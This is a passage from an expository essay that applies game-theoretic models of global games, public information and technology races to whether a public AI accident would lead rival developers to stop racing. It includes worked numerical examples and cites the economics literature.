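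*Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change* (Szkup, 2020) shows that changes other than public news are amplified too. Szkup studies games in which many players decide whether to attack a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate. The total effect of changing any parameter equals its direct effect, with beliefs about the outcome held constant, times a multiplier that comes from players adjusting those beliefs. The multiplier is always greater than 1 and is the same for every parameter. The publicity multiplier is a special case. In the developers' game before the accident, these adjustments would also multiply the effect of a small fine for racing on the required private signal by about 1.9, provided that both developers knew about the fine.

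The multiplier can be large even when public evidence has little effect on behaviour. Szkup finds that the multiplier grows without limit as private information becomes more accurate. Morris and Shin's formula also implies that it becomes large, although they remark that it is very small in this case. If σ were 0.05 instead of 0.5 before the accident, the multiplier would be about 6.7, yet a fall of less than 0.002 in the private signal would cancel out a rise of 0.1 in y. Developers with such accurate tests would give the public evidence little weight, so the multiplier would amplify only a very small direct effect. An accident is most likely to change behaviour if it is informative compared with what developers already know from their own work.

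Some evidence from outside AI suggests that publicity has this extra effect. Morris and Shin report that briefings on market conditions move financial markets more when hundreds of people hear them on a conference call than when each person hears the same information separately. They also describe how Chwe tested the argument about television advertising, starting from the exceptionally high price per viewer of Super Bowl slots. Chwe guessed in advance which products people would want partly because others had them, such as the Apple Macintosh, and which they would not, such as batteries. Makers of the first kind paid a premium for large audiences. The market evidence is anecdotal, and the advertising evidence is indirect because it shows what companies paid to reach viewers, not what viewers believed about each other.

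### What makes an accident public

In the model, both developers see y exactly, and each knows that the other does. Real accidents may fall short of this in several ways. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis set out conditions under which an event can create common knowledge, and these are useful for checking real accidents. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), everyone knows that the event happened, and anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else does. Everyone can draw the relevant conclusion from the event. They also know that they share background information and standards of reasoning, so each can expect the others to draw that conclusion too.

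An accident can be a public signal only if every developer whose restraint matters sees it. An accident known only inside one laboratory is a private signal, however much it frightens the staff. Accidents with the most advanced systems could easily stay private because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, companies' internal capabilities are often private until deployment. A confidential report to a regulator would not make such an accident public among developers either, unless the regulator told all of them and let each know that the others had been told.

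Seeing a warning is different from knowing that others saw it, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. Two guests at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each guest then realises that the other must see a messy face too, since otherwise the other would have wiped their own at the first ring. Both reach for a napkin at the second ring. They already knew that at least one guest was messy, but without the announcement neither could have worked out that their own face was.

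In the developers' game, each extra step of knowledge about the accident lowers the cutoff. The figures below use the same values as the example. In every row except the last, the developer thinks the chain of knowledge goes no further.

| What the developer knows | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| The accident happened, but its rival has not heard | 0.54 |
| Its rival has heard too | 0.48 |
| Its rival knows that it has heard | 0.41 |
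| Its rival knows that it knows its rival has heard | 0.35 |
| All of this is common knowledge | 0.09 |

The developer that expects a danger level of 0.52 holds back from the second row onwards, once it knows that its rival has heard the news. A developer whose own test read 0 instead of 0.4 would expect a danger level of about 0.37 and would hold back only from the fourth row onwards. News that leaks out through private conversations might therefore persuade developers that were already worried, but persuading the less worried ones takes a more public announcement, such as a press conference.

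The developers also have to read the accident in much the same way. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, argue that no information is purely public or purely private. They distinguish a signal's quality (how accurately its source reflects the truth) from its clarity (how far everyone who receives it hears the same thing). In their model, a signal has more influence the more precise it is and the more closely people's readings of it agree. A widely reported accident may still lack clarity if its cause is obscure, because each laboratory's engineers form their own view of what went wrong. It then works partly like a set of private signals. The model is about prices in an economy rather than a choice between two actions, so it applies here only by analogy.

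An agreed account of an accident could be valuable even if it were no more accurate than the accounts developers would have produced separately. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) gives a related formal result. Making players' information more similar, in a sense the paper defines, leaves each player's own beliefs about the state of the world unchanged but makes each more confident that the other shares them. Common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge, therefore holds in more cases. A joint investigation might have a similar effect if the developers trusted it.

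People may not need strict common knowledge of a fact for it to be public between them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines two game-show contestants looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm. Anyone who presses alone loses $100. Neither can judge the height exactly by eye, so each has to allow that the mast looks slightly shorter to the other, and that the other allows for the same thing in turn. After enough of these steps, the height they have to allow for falls below 100 cm, so they do not have strict common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Yet it seems obvious that this fact is public between them. Bozdag and Roy (2025) argue in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* that Lewis's conditions explain why. The contestants' shared view of the stage gives each of them reason to believe that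 the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on. They still have these reasons even though they cannot rule out a shorter mast.

Their argument is about what "public" means, and does not establish that the contestants would press. In the worked example, though, small differences in how developers read the accident should have little effect on what they do, because the cutoff equation has only one solution and a limited number of reasoning steps settles almost every developer's choice.

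Larger disagreements are more serious. One laboratory might take an accident as a sign that the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands, while another blames a competitor's carelessness. If the first laboratory expects the second to dismiss the accident, the top row of the table applies again. With an expected danger level of 0.52, the first laboratory would still race, even though both saw the accident and each knew the other had seen it.

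## When a public accident settles on restraint and when it leaves both outcomes open

In the worked example, the accident left each developer with only one rational plan, under which almost any developer would hold back. That result depended on the public evidence being informative but not too precise. If the accident had revealed the danger more exactly, mutual racing could have returned as a second stable outcome, because very precise public evidence brings developers close to common knowledge of the danger. Under common knowledge, both racing and restraint are equilibria when the danger is in the middle range.

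### Why better evidence can bring racing back

The cutoff κ solves κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where y is the danger level the public evidence suggests and γ rises as that evidence becomes more precise. Plotted against κ, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose slope peaks at √(γ/2π), where κ equals y. If γ is at most 2π, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross only once, whatever y is. If γ is larger, they cross three times for some values of y. Morris and Shin prove that the developers have essentially one rational plan when γ is at most 2π, and several equilibria when there are three crossings.

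The table below gives new calculations for the earlier example, changing only τ, the noise in the public evidence. The private tests still have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, the temptation b is 0, and the public estimate after the accident is 0.6.

| Public noise τ | γ | Estimates y with several cutoffs | Cutoffs when y is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | None | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.09 |
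| 0.3 | 24 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.002, 0.71 and 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 137 | 0.19 to 0.81 | Near 0, 0.63 and near 1 |

The second row shows the accident from the earlier example. At an estimate of 0.6, the extra cutoffs appear once τ falls below about 0.325.

With τ at 0.2, a developer whose own test reads 0.4 expects a danger level of 0.57. If both developers use the cutoff near 0, each is almost certain that the other will hold back, so the expected gain from restraint is 0.57. If both use the cutoff near 1, each is almost certain that the other will race, so restraint brings an expected loss of 0.43. With that higher cutoff, a developer holds back only if its own test reads above 3.5, which is practically impossible when the danger is around 0.6.

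Both patterns are self-fulfilling. A developer at the low cutoff expects its rival to be more worried than it is and to hold back, while a developer at the high cutoff expects its rival to be less worried and to race. The middle cutoff is unlikely to last. If each developer suspected the other was slightly more willing to hold back, each would lower its own cutoff, and both cutoffs would drift towards the low one.

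Precise evidence can still settle the outcome if it is alarming enough. When τ is 0.2, only the low cutoff remains if the public estimate is above 0.81. But Morris and Shin find that as the public noise vanishes, both actions remain possible for any estimate between 0 and 1.

When racing is tempting, this return of several outcomes can help developers by making mutual restraint possible. With b at 0.4 and τ at 0.4, the only cutoff was about 0.85, so both developers kept racing after the accident. Lowering τ to 0.2, which makes the evidence more precise, produces several cutoffs for estimates between 0.57 and 0.83. At an estimate of 0.6, the lowest cutoff is about 0.41, so both developers could hold back.

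Better private tests have the opposite effect. With b at 0 and τ at 0.2, reducing the noise in the tests from 0.5 to 0.13 would restore a single cutoff, at about 0.11. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) similarly analyzes signals that become ever more precise. The equilibria approach those under common knowledge if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private signals' variance. So in the developers' game, if τ is already small and then halves, σ has to fall to about a quarter of its previous value to preserve a single outcome.

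### Evidence that developers create themselves

Private tests may affect public evidence. After an accident, investors trade on what they know, and developers watch share prices and each other's behaviour. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) studies how prices reveal private information in a game of the kind Szkup analyses, where many people decide whether to attack a regime. Before deciding, they trade an asset whose return depends on the regime's strength. When their private information improves, they trade on it more aggressively, so the price reveals more to everyone.

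In their basic model, the noise in the price is proportional to the square of the noise in private information, so halving the private noise cuts the price noise to a quarter. The price noise falls fast enough to reverse the usual result, and sufficiently precise private information now guarantees several equilibria. The same reversal occurs without a financial market if people see a noisy public signal of how many others are attacking.

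For AI developers, such a signal might be a rival's delayed release or a halt in its orders for computing power. Better safety tests would otherwise remove the racing outcome, but they may bring it back if they make these reactions more informative. The strength of the effect depends on how well the reactions track the danger. In a version of Angeletos and Werning's model where the asset's return depends partly on unrelated things, the price can stay noisy enough to restore a single outcome as private information becomes very precise. AI companies' share prices reflect much besides safety, so this exception could well apply to them.

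### How much confidence restraint requires

When both outcomes are stable, each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If b is 0, a developer holds back only if it puts that chance at 1 − θ or higher, which is 40% at a danger level of 0.6. If b is 0.4, the threshold at the same danger level is two-thirds.

Common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, is useful here. Suppose restraint is the best choice for any developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability at least p. Morris and Shin show that an equilibrium then exists in which both hold back whenever the payoffs are common p-belief.

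Monderer and Samet also found a way to check this without going through each step, by looking for an event that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it happens. Suppose a regulator publishes an accident report and each of two developers has an independent 10% chance of missing it. A developer that reads the report is then 90% sure that the other has read it too, so whenever both have read it, each believes with 90% probability that both have. If the report makes the danger clear, it can support restraint by its readers at any danger level above 0.1 when b is 0, or above about 0.46 when b is 0.4.

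In the electronic mail game, messages rarely went missing, but every confirmation created new doubt about whether it had arrived. A single broadcast that people sometimes miss can therefore do more for restraint than a long chain of very reliable private messages.

Under common p-belief, restraint can be an equilibrium, but mutual racing may be one too. If two readers of the accident report each expect the other to ignore it, both will race, and both will have predicted correctly. Hellwig found that the equilibria approach those of common knowledge under the same condition that makes common p-belief approach common knowledge. Clearer public evidence can therefore give each side better grounds to trust the other, but also make the outcome depend more on whether they do.

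### Focal points and agreed triggers

The developers might settle on one outcome because it stands out. An accident might make restraint the obvious response, particularly if regulators and the developers' own staff all call for it at once. But racing also stands out, because it is what the developers were already doing. At a danger level of 0.6 with no temptation, restraint is better for the two developers together and is also the best reply to a rival equally likely to race or hold back. With the temptation b at 0.4, restraint is still better for both, but racing is the best reply to such a rival. A focal point for restraint would then have to overcome both the habit of racing and each developer's caution about what the other will do.

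In July 2012, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, report that many commentators credit the speech with moving the euro area from a self-fulfilling bad equilibrium to a good one. Draghi could back his promise with the central bank's money, so the speech may have changed investors' payoffs as well as their expectations of each other. A regulator or laboratory head who called for restraint would have less to back it with.

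Developers could also decide in advance what an accident will mean. The economist Robert Aumann formalised this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on an outside signal and nobody gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. At a traffic light, for example, drivers stop at red because they expect the cross traffic to go, although the colour doesn't indicate how dangerous the junction is. Economists call signals "sunspots" when they affect behaviour without carrying information about the underlying state.

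Two developers might publicly commit to stop training larger models for six months if any AI system escapes its operator's control and causes a specified amount of damage. If such an accident happens and each expects the other to keep its word, both do best to stop, as long as the danger level is above b. Even if the accident reveals nothing new about the danger, the developers can use it as a signal to stop, without another round of talks to agree on the timing.

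The trigger has to be clear enough for each developer to predict how the other will interpret it. Suppose θ is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will stop. Stopping is still worthwhile if there is a 20% chance that the rival will say the accident does not qualify, but not if the chance is 40%. In that case, both developers may race after an accident that each privately thinks meets the definition. A named body that decides whether the trigger has been met could reduce this risk, even if it knew no more about AI than the developers did.

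An agreed trigger cannot make developers act against their interests, so in a prisoner's dilemma the commitment would need penalties to back it. In Chicken, a signal could lead only one developer to stop, because one stopping while the other races is an equilibrium. An accident could select that outcome if both developers expect the one responsible to stop and its rival to continue.

### Whether small changes in beliefs undo the prediction

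All these predictions depend on what developers believe about each other's beliefs, which nobody can observe in full. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that could not be a best reply. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) implies that when both racing and restraint are rationalizable, a small change in beliefs can make racing the only rationalizable choice, and a different small change can do the same for restraint. The new prediction then holds under further small changes.

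The difference between two sets of beliefs counts as "small" here if they almost agree for many steps of the chain, however much they differ further along it. Even a researcher who knew what each laboratory thought about the danger, what it thought its rival thought, and so on for fifty steps could not rule out either prediction.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with two versions of the electronic mail game, both with a danger level of 0.4 and no temptation. In the first, the technology might instead be harmless, and both developers race, as in Rubinstein's original. In the second, the danger level might instead be 1.2, at which a developer would hold back whatever its rival did. Restraint spreads from one message to the next, so both developers hold back even after many messages have confirmed that the danger is only 0.4.

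At a danger level of 0.4, restraint can spread only if at least a third of messages go missing, whereas racing can spread even if only 1% do. Restraint requires a developer to be 60% confident that its rival will also show restraint. Weinstein and Yildiz assume that half of all messages go missing, so a developer that has heard no reply is two-thirds sure that its last message was lost, which is enough for restraint to spread. If only 1% went missing, it would be 50.25% sure, which is not enough.

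The second version also starts from an even chance that the danger is extreme. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that this matters to people who judge closeness by the probabilities before anyone receives a message. Atsushi Kajii and Morris, who use such a standard, call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost certain to be the stated ones has an equilibrium in which players almost always choose the same actions as in the original. In the developers' game, restraint passes this test when θ is at least (1 + b)/2, the cutoff with private signals alone, and fails it when θ is 0.4.

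Weinstein and Yildiz's result also requires each action to be dominant at some possible danger level. This condition fails if the danger is wholly shared, because restraint is then never dominant and no change in beliefs about the danger can make it the only rational choice. Penta (2013) argues that in many settings the condition makes the test of robustness unnecessarily demanding, because it relaxes every assumption about payoffs that players hold in common.

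Morris and colleagues reply differently. They find that only one action is rational when there is near-common certainty about beliefs on rank. The theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz remains valid, but it does not establish which kinds of belief are plausible. People could at least ask developers how likely they think it is that their own readings are more alarming than their rivals'.

This gives another explanation of why precise public evidence brings back racing. In 2007 slides for an early version of the work, Morris and colleagues show that public evidence makes a player with a higher signal more confident of ranking high. In the example with τ at 0.2, a developer whose test reads 1.1 thinks there is a 79% chance that its test was more alarming than its rival's, while a developer whose test reads 0.1 puts that chance at 21%. Without public evidence, both would put it at 50%. Morris and colleagues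 compare this to someone whose political views change after a major national event and who wonders whether the rest of the country has changed too.

### Why a sudden accident may do more than a slow build-up

A big enough shock could make developers unsure of their rank again. Morris and Yildiz study a game with many players and the same payoffs as the developers' game when b is 0. A common shock and a smaller personal shock change each player's payoff, but the player sees only the total change. The common shock has "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible, while extreme personal shocks are much less likely. A player that sees a very large change therefore attributes nearly all of it to the common shock, and has little idea whether its own change was larger or smaller than the others'.

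Such a player chooses as if the others will split evenly between the two actions. For the developers, a sudden large rise in perceived danger makes restraint the only rational choice at levels above 0.5. A slow rise does not have this effect. In Morris and Yildiz's main example, perceived danger must reach about 0.74 before restraint is the only rational choice regardless of the size of the latest shock.

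They also simulate players who keep doing what most did in the previous period for as long as it remains rational. When the value of investing falls gradually from 0.5 to 0.35, nearly all keep investing. When it falls to the same level in one step, nearly all stop. The model treats the two actions symmetrically, so a sudden rise in danger from 0.5 to 0.65 could end a race that would have continued through a gradual rise. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect an accident to produce restraint after years of accumulating warnings have failed to.

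The result depends on how the shocks are distributed. If both kinds follow bell curves, as in the worked example, large shocks lose their special effect. Morris and Yildiz defend the assumption that the common shock has fat tails by arguing that people often do not know how variable it is, which seems reasonable for a new technology. It is less clear that developers would differ only slightly in how they interpreted an accident. A laboratory shocked by the accident could not assume that a rival was about as alarmed if the rival could plausibly dismiss the whole event.

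### Conditions for an accident to tip play into restraint

For two equally capable developers that are already racing, the models suggest these conditions:

1. **The temptation is limited.** It is below 1, and the accident shows that θ is above b. Otherwise mutual restraint either is not an equilibrium or needs a danger level so high that each developer would stop alone.
2. **The news reaches both developers.** Each also expects the other to have received it and to draw roughly the same conclusion from it.
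3. **Each is confident enough in the other.** The chance it gives to the other holding back has to exceed (1 − θ)/(1 − b).
4. **Something justifies that confidence.** The public evidence may be alarming enough to leave only a low cutoff. A sudden shock may leave developers unsure which of them is more alarmed, in which case θ has to be above (1 + b)/2. Failing both, the developers need a focal point or a trigger agreed beforehand, and θ only has to be above b.

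## How public information can make matters worse

A public accident strongly influences developers because each uses it to predict what the others will do. This helps if the accident gives a fair picture of the danger, but a misleading public account can lead every developer to make the same mistake at once. Even an accurate account can encourage racing if it shows how capable a rival is or helps someone stir up distrust.

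### Matching the facts and matching each other

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study the effect of misleading public signals in a model where many players each choose a number. Each player wants their number to be close to an unknown true value θ and to the other players' numbers. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on matching each other. Everyone sees the same public signal y, and each player also sees a private signal x.

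The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If the public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, a player who cared only about the true value would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, Morris and Shin's players give it a weight of

w = α / (α + β(1 − r)).

When α and β are both 1 and r is 0.8, the evidence alone justifies a weight of 0.5 on the public signal, but the players give it 0.83. A player who expects the others to use 0.5 does best to use 0.7, because the public signal predicts their choices better than the player's private signal does. If everyone uses 0.7, the best weight is 0.78, and further adjustments bring it to 0.83. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, although every player is acting rationally.

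To see whether the players end up worse off, look at their average payoff. Their efforts to match each other cancel out in the average, because Morris and Shin assume that a player who gets closer to the crowd gains only at the others' expense. All that remains is how far the players' numbers are from θ. The average squared error is

loss = w²/α + (1 − w)²/β.

The first term is the error that everyone shares, and the second comes from the players' separate private errors. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives

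loss = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

Differentiating this with respect to α gives

d(loss)/dα = (β(2r − 1)(1 − r) − α) / (α + β(1 − r))³.

More precise public information therefore increases the loss when r is above one half and

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r)).

The table shows what happens as the public signal improves, with β at 1 and r at 0.8.

| Public precision α | Weight on the public signal | Loss in equilibrium | Loss with the weight the evidence warrants |
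|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

An imprecise public signal leaves players worse off than no signal. At a precision of 0.05, players should give the signal a weight of about 0.05, but they give it 0.2 because they expect others to follow it. The loss peaks at a precision of 0.12 and then falls. From 0.6 upwards, players are at least as well off as without the signal.

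### How often the harm occurs

Svensson (2006) argued that this result largely supports openness by central banks, although many readers had taken it as an argument against openness. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one eighth, at r = 3/4, so extra public precision can do harm only if each player's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. For other values of r the requirement is stricter, and if r is one half or less, more public precision always helps. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a single investor would know so much more about the economy than a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analyzing data.

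Svensson also found that having a public signal makes players better off than having none whenever α exceeds β(2r − 1), which is always less than β. A public signal as precise as each private one is therefore better than none, however much players care about matching each other.

In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted both conclusions. They noted that the precision needed to justify disclosure is still high when r is close to 1, and that whether a real announcement reaches it is an empirical question. They also questioned the original model's assumption that the errors in different signals are unrelated. If a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold, everybody's private information may contain the same error.

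Their example has two players, r set to 0.5, and an official body that can consult two sources. One source is independent, while the other contains the same error as the players' private signals. Combining the sources gives a more accurate estimate, but players then treat the shared error as if it had been confirmed. If the second source contains twice as much of that error as the private signals do, their formula gives a loss of about 0.39 when the body publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 when it publishes only the independent source. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume equal amounts of the error, in which case the combined estimate is better. After an AI accident, investigators who relied on the same safety tests as the developers could create this problem by repeating the tests' blind spots in an official report.

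James and Lawler (2007) find in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when a central bank can act on the economy directly as well as make announcements.

### When matching each other is worth something

Morris and Shin's players gain nothing as a group from matching each other. Angeletos and Pavan's *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007) compares how strongly players want to match each other with how strongly they would have to want it to achieve the highest average payoff. An earlier version, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), gives a formula for this ideal strength: 1 minus the ratio of the harm from shared errors to the harm from separate ones. In Morris and Shin's game the two kinds of error are equally harmful,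 so the ideal strength is zero and any wish to match others is excessive.

Angeletos and Pavan contrast this with a game in which investment pays more when others invest more. Investors would do best as a group if they wanted to match one another twice as strongly as they do. They follow public news too little, and more precise public information always makes them better off on average.

The choice between racing and restraint is closer to the investment game. At a danger level of 0.4 with no temptation, two developers have a combined payoff of 0.8 if both hold back, 0 if both race and −0.6 if only one holds back. A mismatch is the worst outcome, so evidence that helps the developers make the same choice is valuable. Angeletos and Pavan's theorems do not apply directly, because they assume that players choose how much to do rather than whether to do it and that there is only one equilibrium.

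The risk of a shared mistake does carry over, and a choice between two actions makes it more abrupt. In the worked example, private tests had a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and b was 0. If the true danger level is 0.6, there is a 34% chance that both developers hold back with private tests alone. Unbiased public evidence with a standard deviation τ of 0.4 raises that chance to nearly 60% on average, so it is clearly worth having in this example. But there is a 40% chance that the public evidence points to a danger level below 0.495, which leaves only a high cutoff. Both developers are then very unlikely to hold back, even if their own tests were alarming.

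Morris and Shin discuss whether to publish early figures or wait for more accurate ones, a choice that would also arise after an AI accident. Early figures help people act in time, but people may give the errors in them too much weight, and corrections may come too late. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought the noise in the monthly ones was making markets too volatile. Similarly, a provisional report attributing the accident to a simple configuration mistake could lead developers to resume racing before the full investigation was finished. Morris and Shin also warn that players have less reason to gather private information when public news largely determines what everyone does. Developers might then cut back on the tests that could have exposed an error in the public account.

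Accurate information can also do harm if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Angeletos and Pavan find that both public and private information can lower welfare when the equilibrium would be poor even if everybody knew the truth. For example, if the danger level is 0.3 and the temptation is 0.4, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Two developers that both overestimated the danger might hold back and get 0.3 each. If a careful investigation then corrected them, both would race and get nothing. This is hardly an argument for misleading developers, since the same ignorance could lead them to race when restraint was possible.

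### When an accident reassures

An accident can make racing more likely even if it is bad news. Before the accident in the worked example, public evidence put the danger at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff was about 0.535. Suppose a milder accident, quickly contained and with little damage, raised the public estimate only to 0.4 but reduced its standard deviation to 0.4, as the more serious accident did. The cutoff would rise to about 0.91.

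As in the earlier example with temptation, precise evidence of a moderate danger leads each developer to expect its rival to race. The old estimate of 0.3 was lower, but it was too vague for either developer to infer much about the other.

Consider a developer whose own test reads 0.8.

| | Before the accident | Only this developer learns of it | Both see it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected danger level | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
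| Cutoff | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.91 |
| Better choice | Restrain | Restrain | Race |

The developer finds the accident somewhat reassuring, because its own test was more alarming than the public evidence. It would still hold back if it alone had learned of the accident. But once the news is public, it thinks its rival has only about a 2% chance of holding back, so it races. If the true danger level is 0.6, the chance that any one developer holds back falls from about 50% before the accident to about 1% after it.

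Near misses may be the accidents most likely to make matters worse. If a dangerous system escapes its operator's control but causes little harm, some people will conclude that control is fragile and others that the safeguards worked. A laboratory that doesn't believe the safeguards worked may still race if it expects its rivals to believe they did.

### When an accident shows what a rival can do

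An AI accident may show how capable a system is as well as how dangerous. If a developer's system broke out of a secure network by finding flaws that nobody knew about, rivals would learn that such systems are hard to control. They would also learn that the developer had built one that could find those flaws.

News of a rival's capability can increase the loss from being left behind, and the danger level θ is measured in units of that loss. If an accident raises the value of mutual restraint by half but doubles the loss, a θ of 0.6 falls to 0.45. With private signals and no temptation, the cutoff is 0.5, so two developers that would have held back now race, although both think the technology is more dangerous than before.

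*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races and examines information about capability separately from information about danger. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

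When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It can set its safety as high as that lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it went higher, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams. The second column is for capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, and the third is for capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

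| What teams know about capability | Higher enmity, wider range | Lower enmity, narrower range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in this model because a team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell when cutting corners would be decisive. But real developers know a lot about their own systems, so the last two rows are more relevant. Which of them is safer depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless called the general pattern a "curse of too much information".

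Their model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model of two competing states, a lead in performance makes winning more likely but not certain, and a "decisiveness" parameter determines how much more likely. By the paper's formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10.

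They find that information about capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, while states that discover they are close may cut safety sharply in order to win. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In less decisive races, the calming effect is stronger. This substantially corrects the earlier model, which assumes that the leader always wins, an extreme case of decisiveness.

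Uncertainty about a rival can also be dangerous, as the race for the atomic bomb shows. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans preferred speed to safety partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. They quote Albert Einstein as saying, in a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

The effect of an AI accident therefore depends partly on whose accident it is. The leader may feel able to slow down if the accident exposes a rival as much weaker than feared, but both have more reason to hurry if it shows that a supposed laggard has nearly caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. An accident that leaked the leader's methods could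 help the laggard catch up. Investigators might reduce these risks by publishing the cause of an accident without the technical details of the system. But leaving out those details would make the report less convincing evidence of danger, and rivals would probably try to work them out.

### When somebody uses an accident to provoke

Developers may hear about an accident from people who want a race to continue. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) analyzes how a third party can start a conflict just by sending a public message. Two players each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action, and only the player itself knows how much its own aggression would harm it. The best replies match those in the developers' table if "aggressive" means racing and each developer has its own danger level, known only to itself and unrelated to its rival's. When b is below 1, the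 choices are complements.

For example, suppose b is 0.2 and each developer's danger level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a third party, each developer races if its danger level is below 0.33. This happens about 17% of the time, so in most pairs both developers would hold back.

The model can also include a provocateur, perhaps an investor or official, who knows the first developer's danger level and can make a public statement. The provocateur wants the first developer to race and the second to hold back, and both developers know this. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, the provocateur speaks out only when the first developer's danger level is between about 0.34 and 0.6. A developer in this range would normally hold back, but would race if it became frightened enough of its rival.

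The second developer understands the statement and expects the first to race, so it races too unless its own danger level is above 1. This gives it a 50% chance of racing. The first developer foresees this and races, as the second expected. The statement works because each developer sees that the other has heard it, even though it contains no evidence about the technology and nobody has to believe that the provocateur is well-meaning.

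The provocateur's silence also makes matters slightly worse. It lets the second developer infer that the first was not easy to frighten. Developers who are easy to frighten would have held back if not provoked, so ruling them out makes the first developer more likely to race. In this example, the second developer's own chance of racing rises from 16.7% to 17.9%. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. They prove that both players, whatever their private costs, would be better off without the provocateur.

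The players might try to agree to ignore the provocation, but they have little reason to believe each other, like rival developers exchanging private warnings. A leader who fails to respond may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran. If looking tough brings a large enough reward and some technical conditions hold, the only equilibrium is the one with provocation.

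A public accident would give a provocateur an audience and a plausible story, for example that a rival was about to exploit the victim's difficulties. But the model assumes that the provocateur has inside knowledge of one side and that each player's costs are unrelated to the other's, and these assumptions may not hold after an accident. If the accident alarmed everyone, a developer could infer something about its rival's fears from its own, which might make a provocation less effective.

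Peaceful messages don't have a matching effect. If the choices are complements, a third party known to want both sides to hold back would send the most calming message whatever it knew, so the message reveals nothing and the players ignore it. A campaign group that always favours slowing down therefore cannot change developers' expectations of each other just by calling for restraint after an accident. It would have to offer new evidence or change the payoffs.

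If b is above 1, as in Chicken, a pacifist's message can have an effect but a provocateur's cannot. Peace protests at one developer could then persuade it to back down but make its rival more likely to race.

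## Whether restraint lasts: timing, monitoring and trust

In the models so far, each developer chooses once. After a real accident, developers would choose repeatedly while watching each other and learning more about the danger. Two developers might both stop on the day of the accident and be racing again a month later, or they might keep racing after one accident and stop after the next.

### What developers learn from the first response

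*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models players who can attack a regime repeatedly. The regime falls if enough of them attack in the same period. If it survives, everyone learns that it was not weak enough to fall, which makes them less willing to attack again. But each player keeps gathering private information, which can eventually make another attack possible, though not certain.

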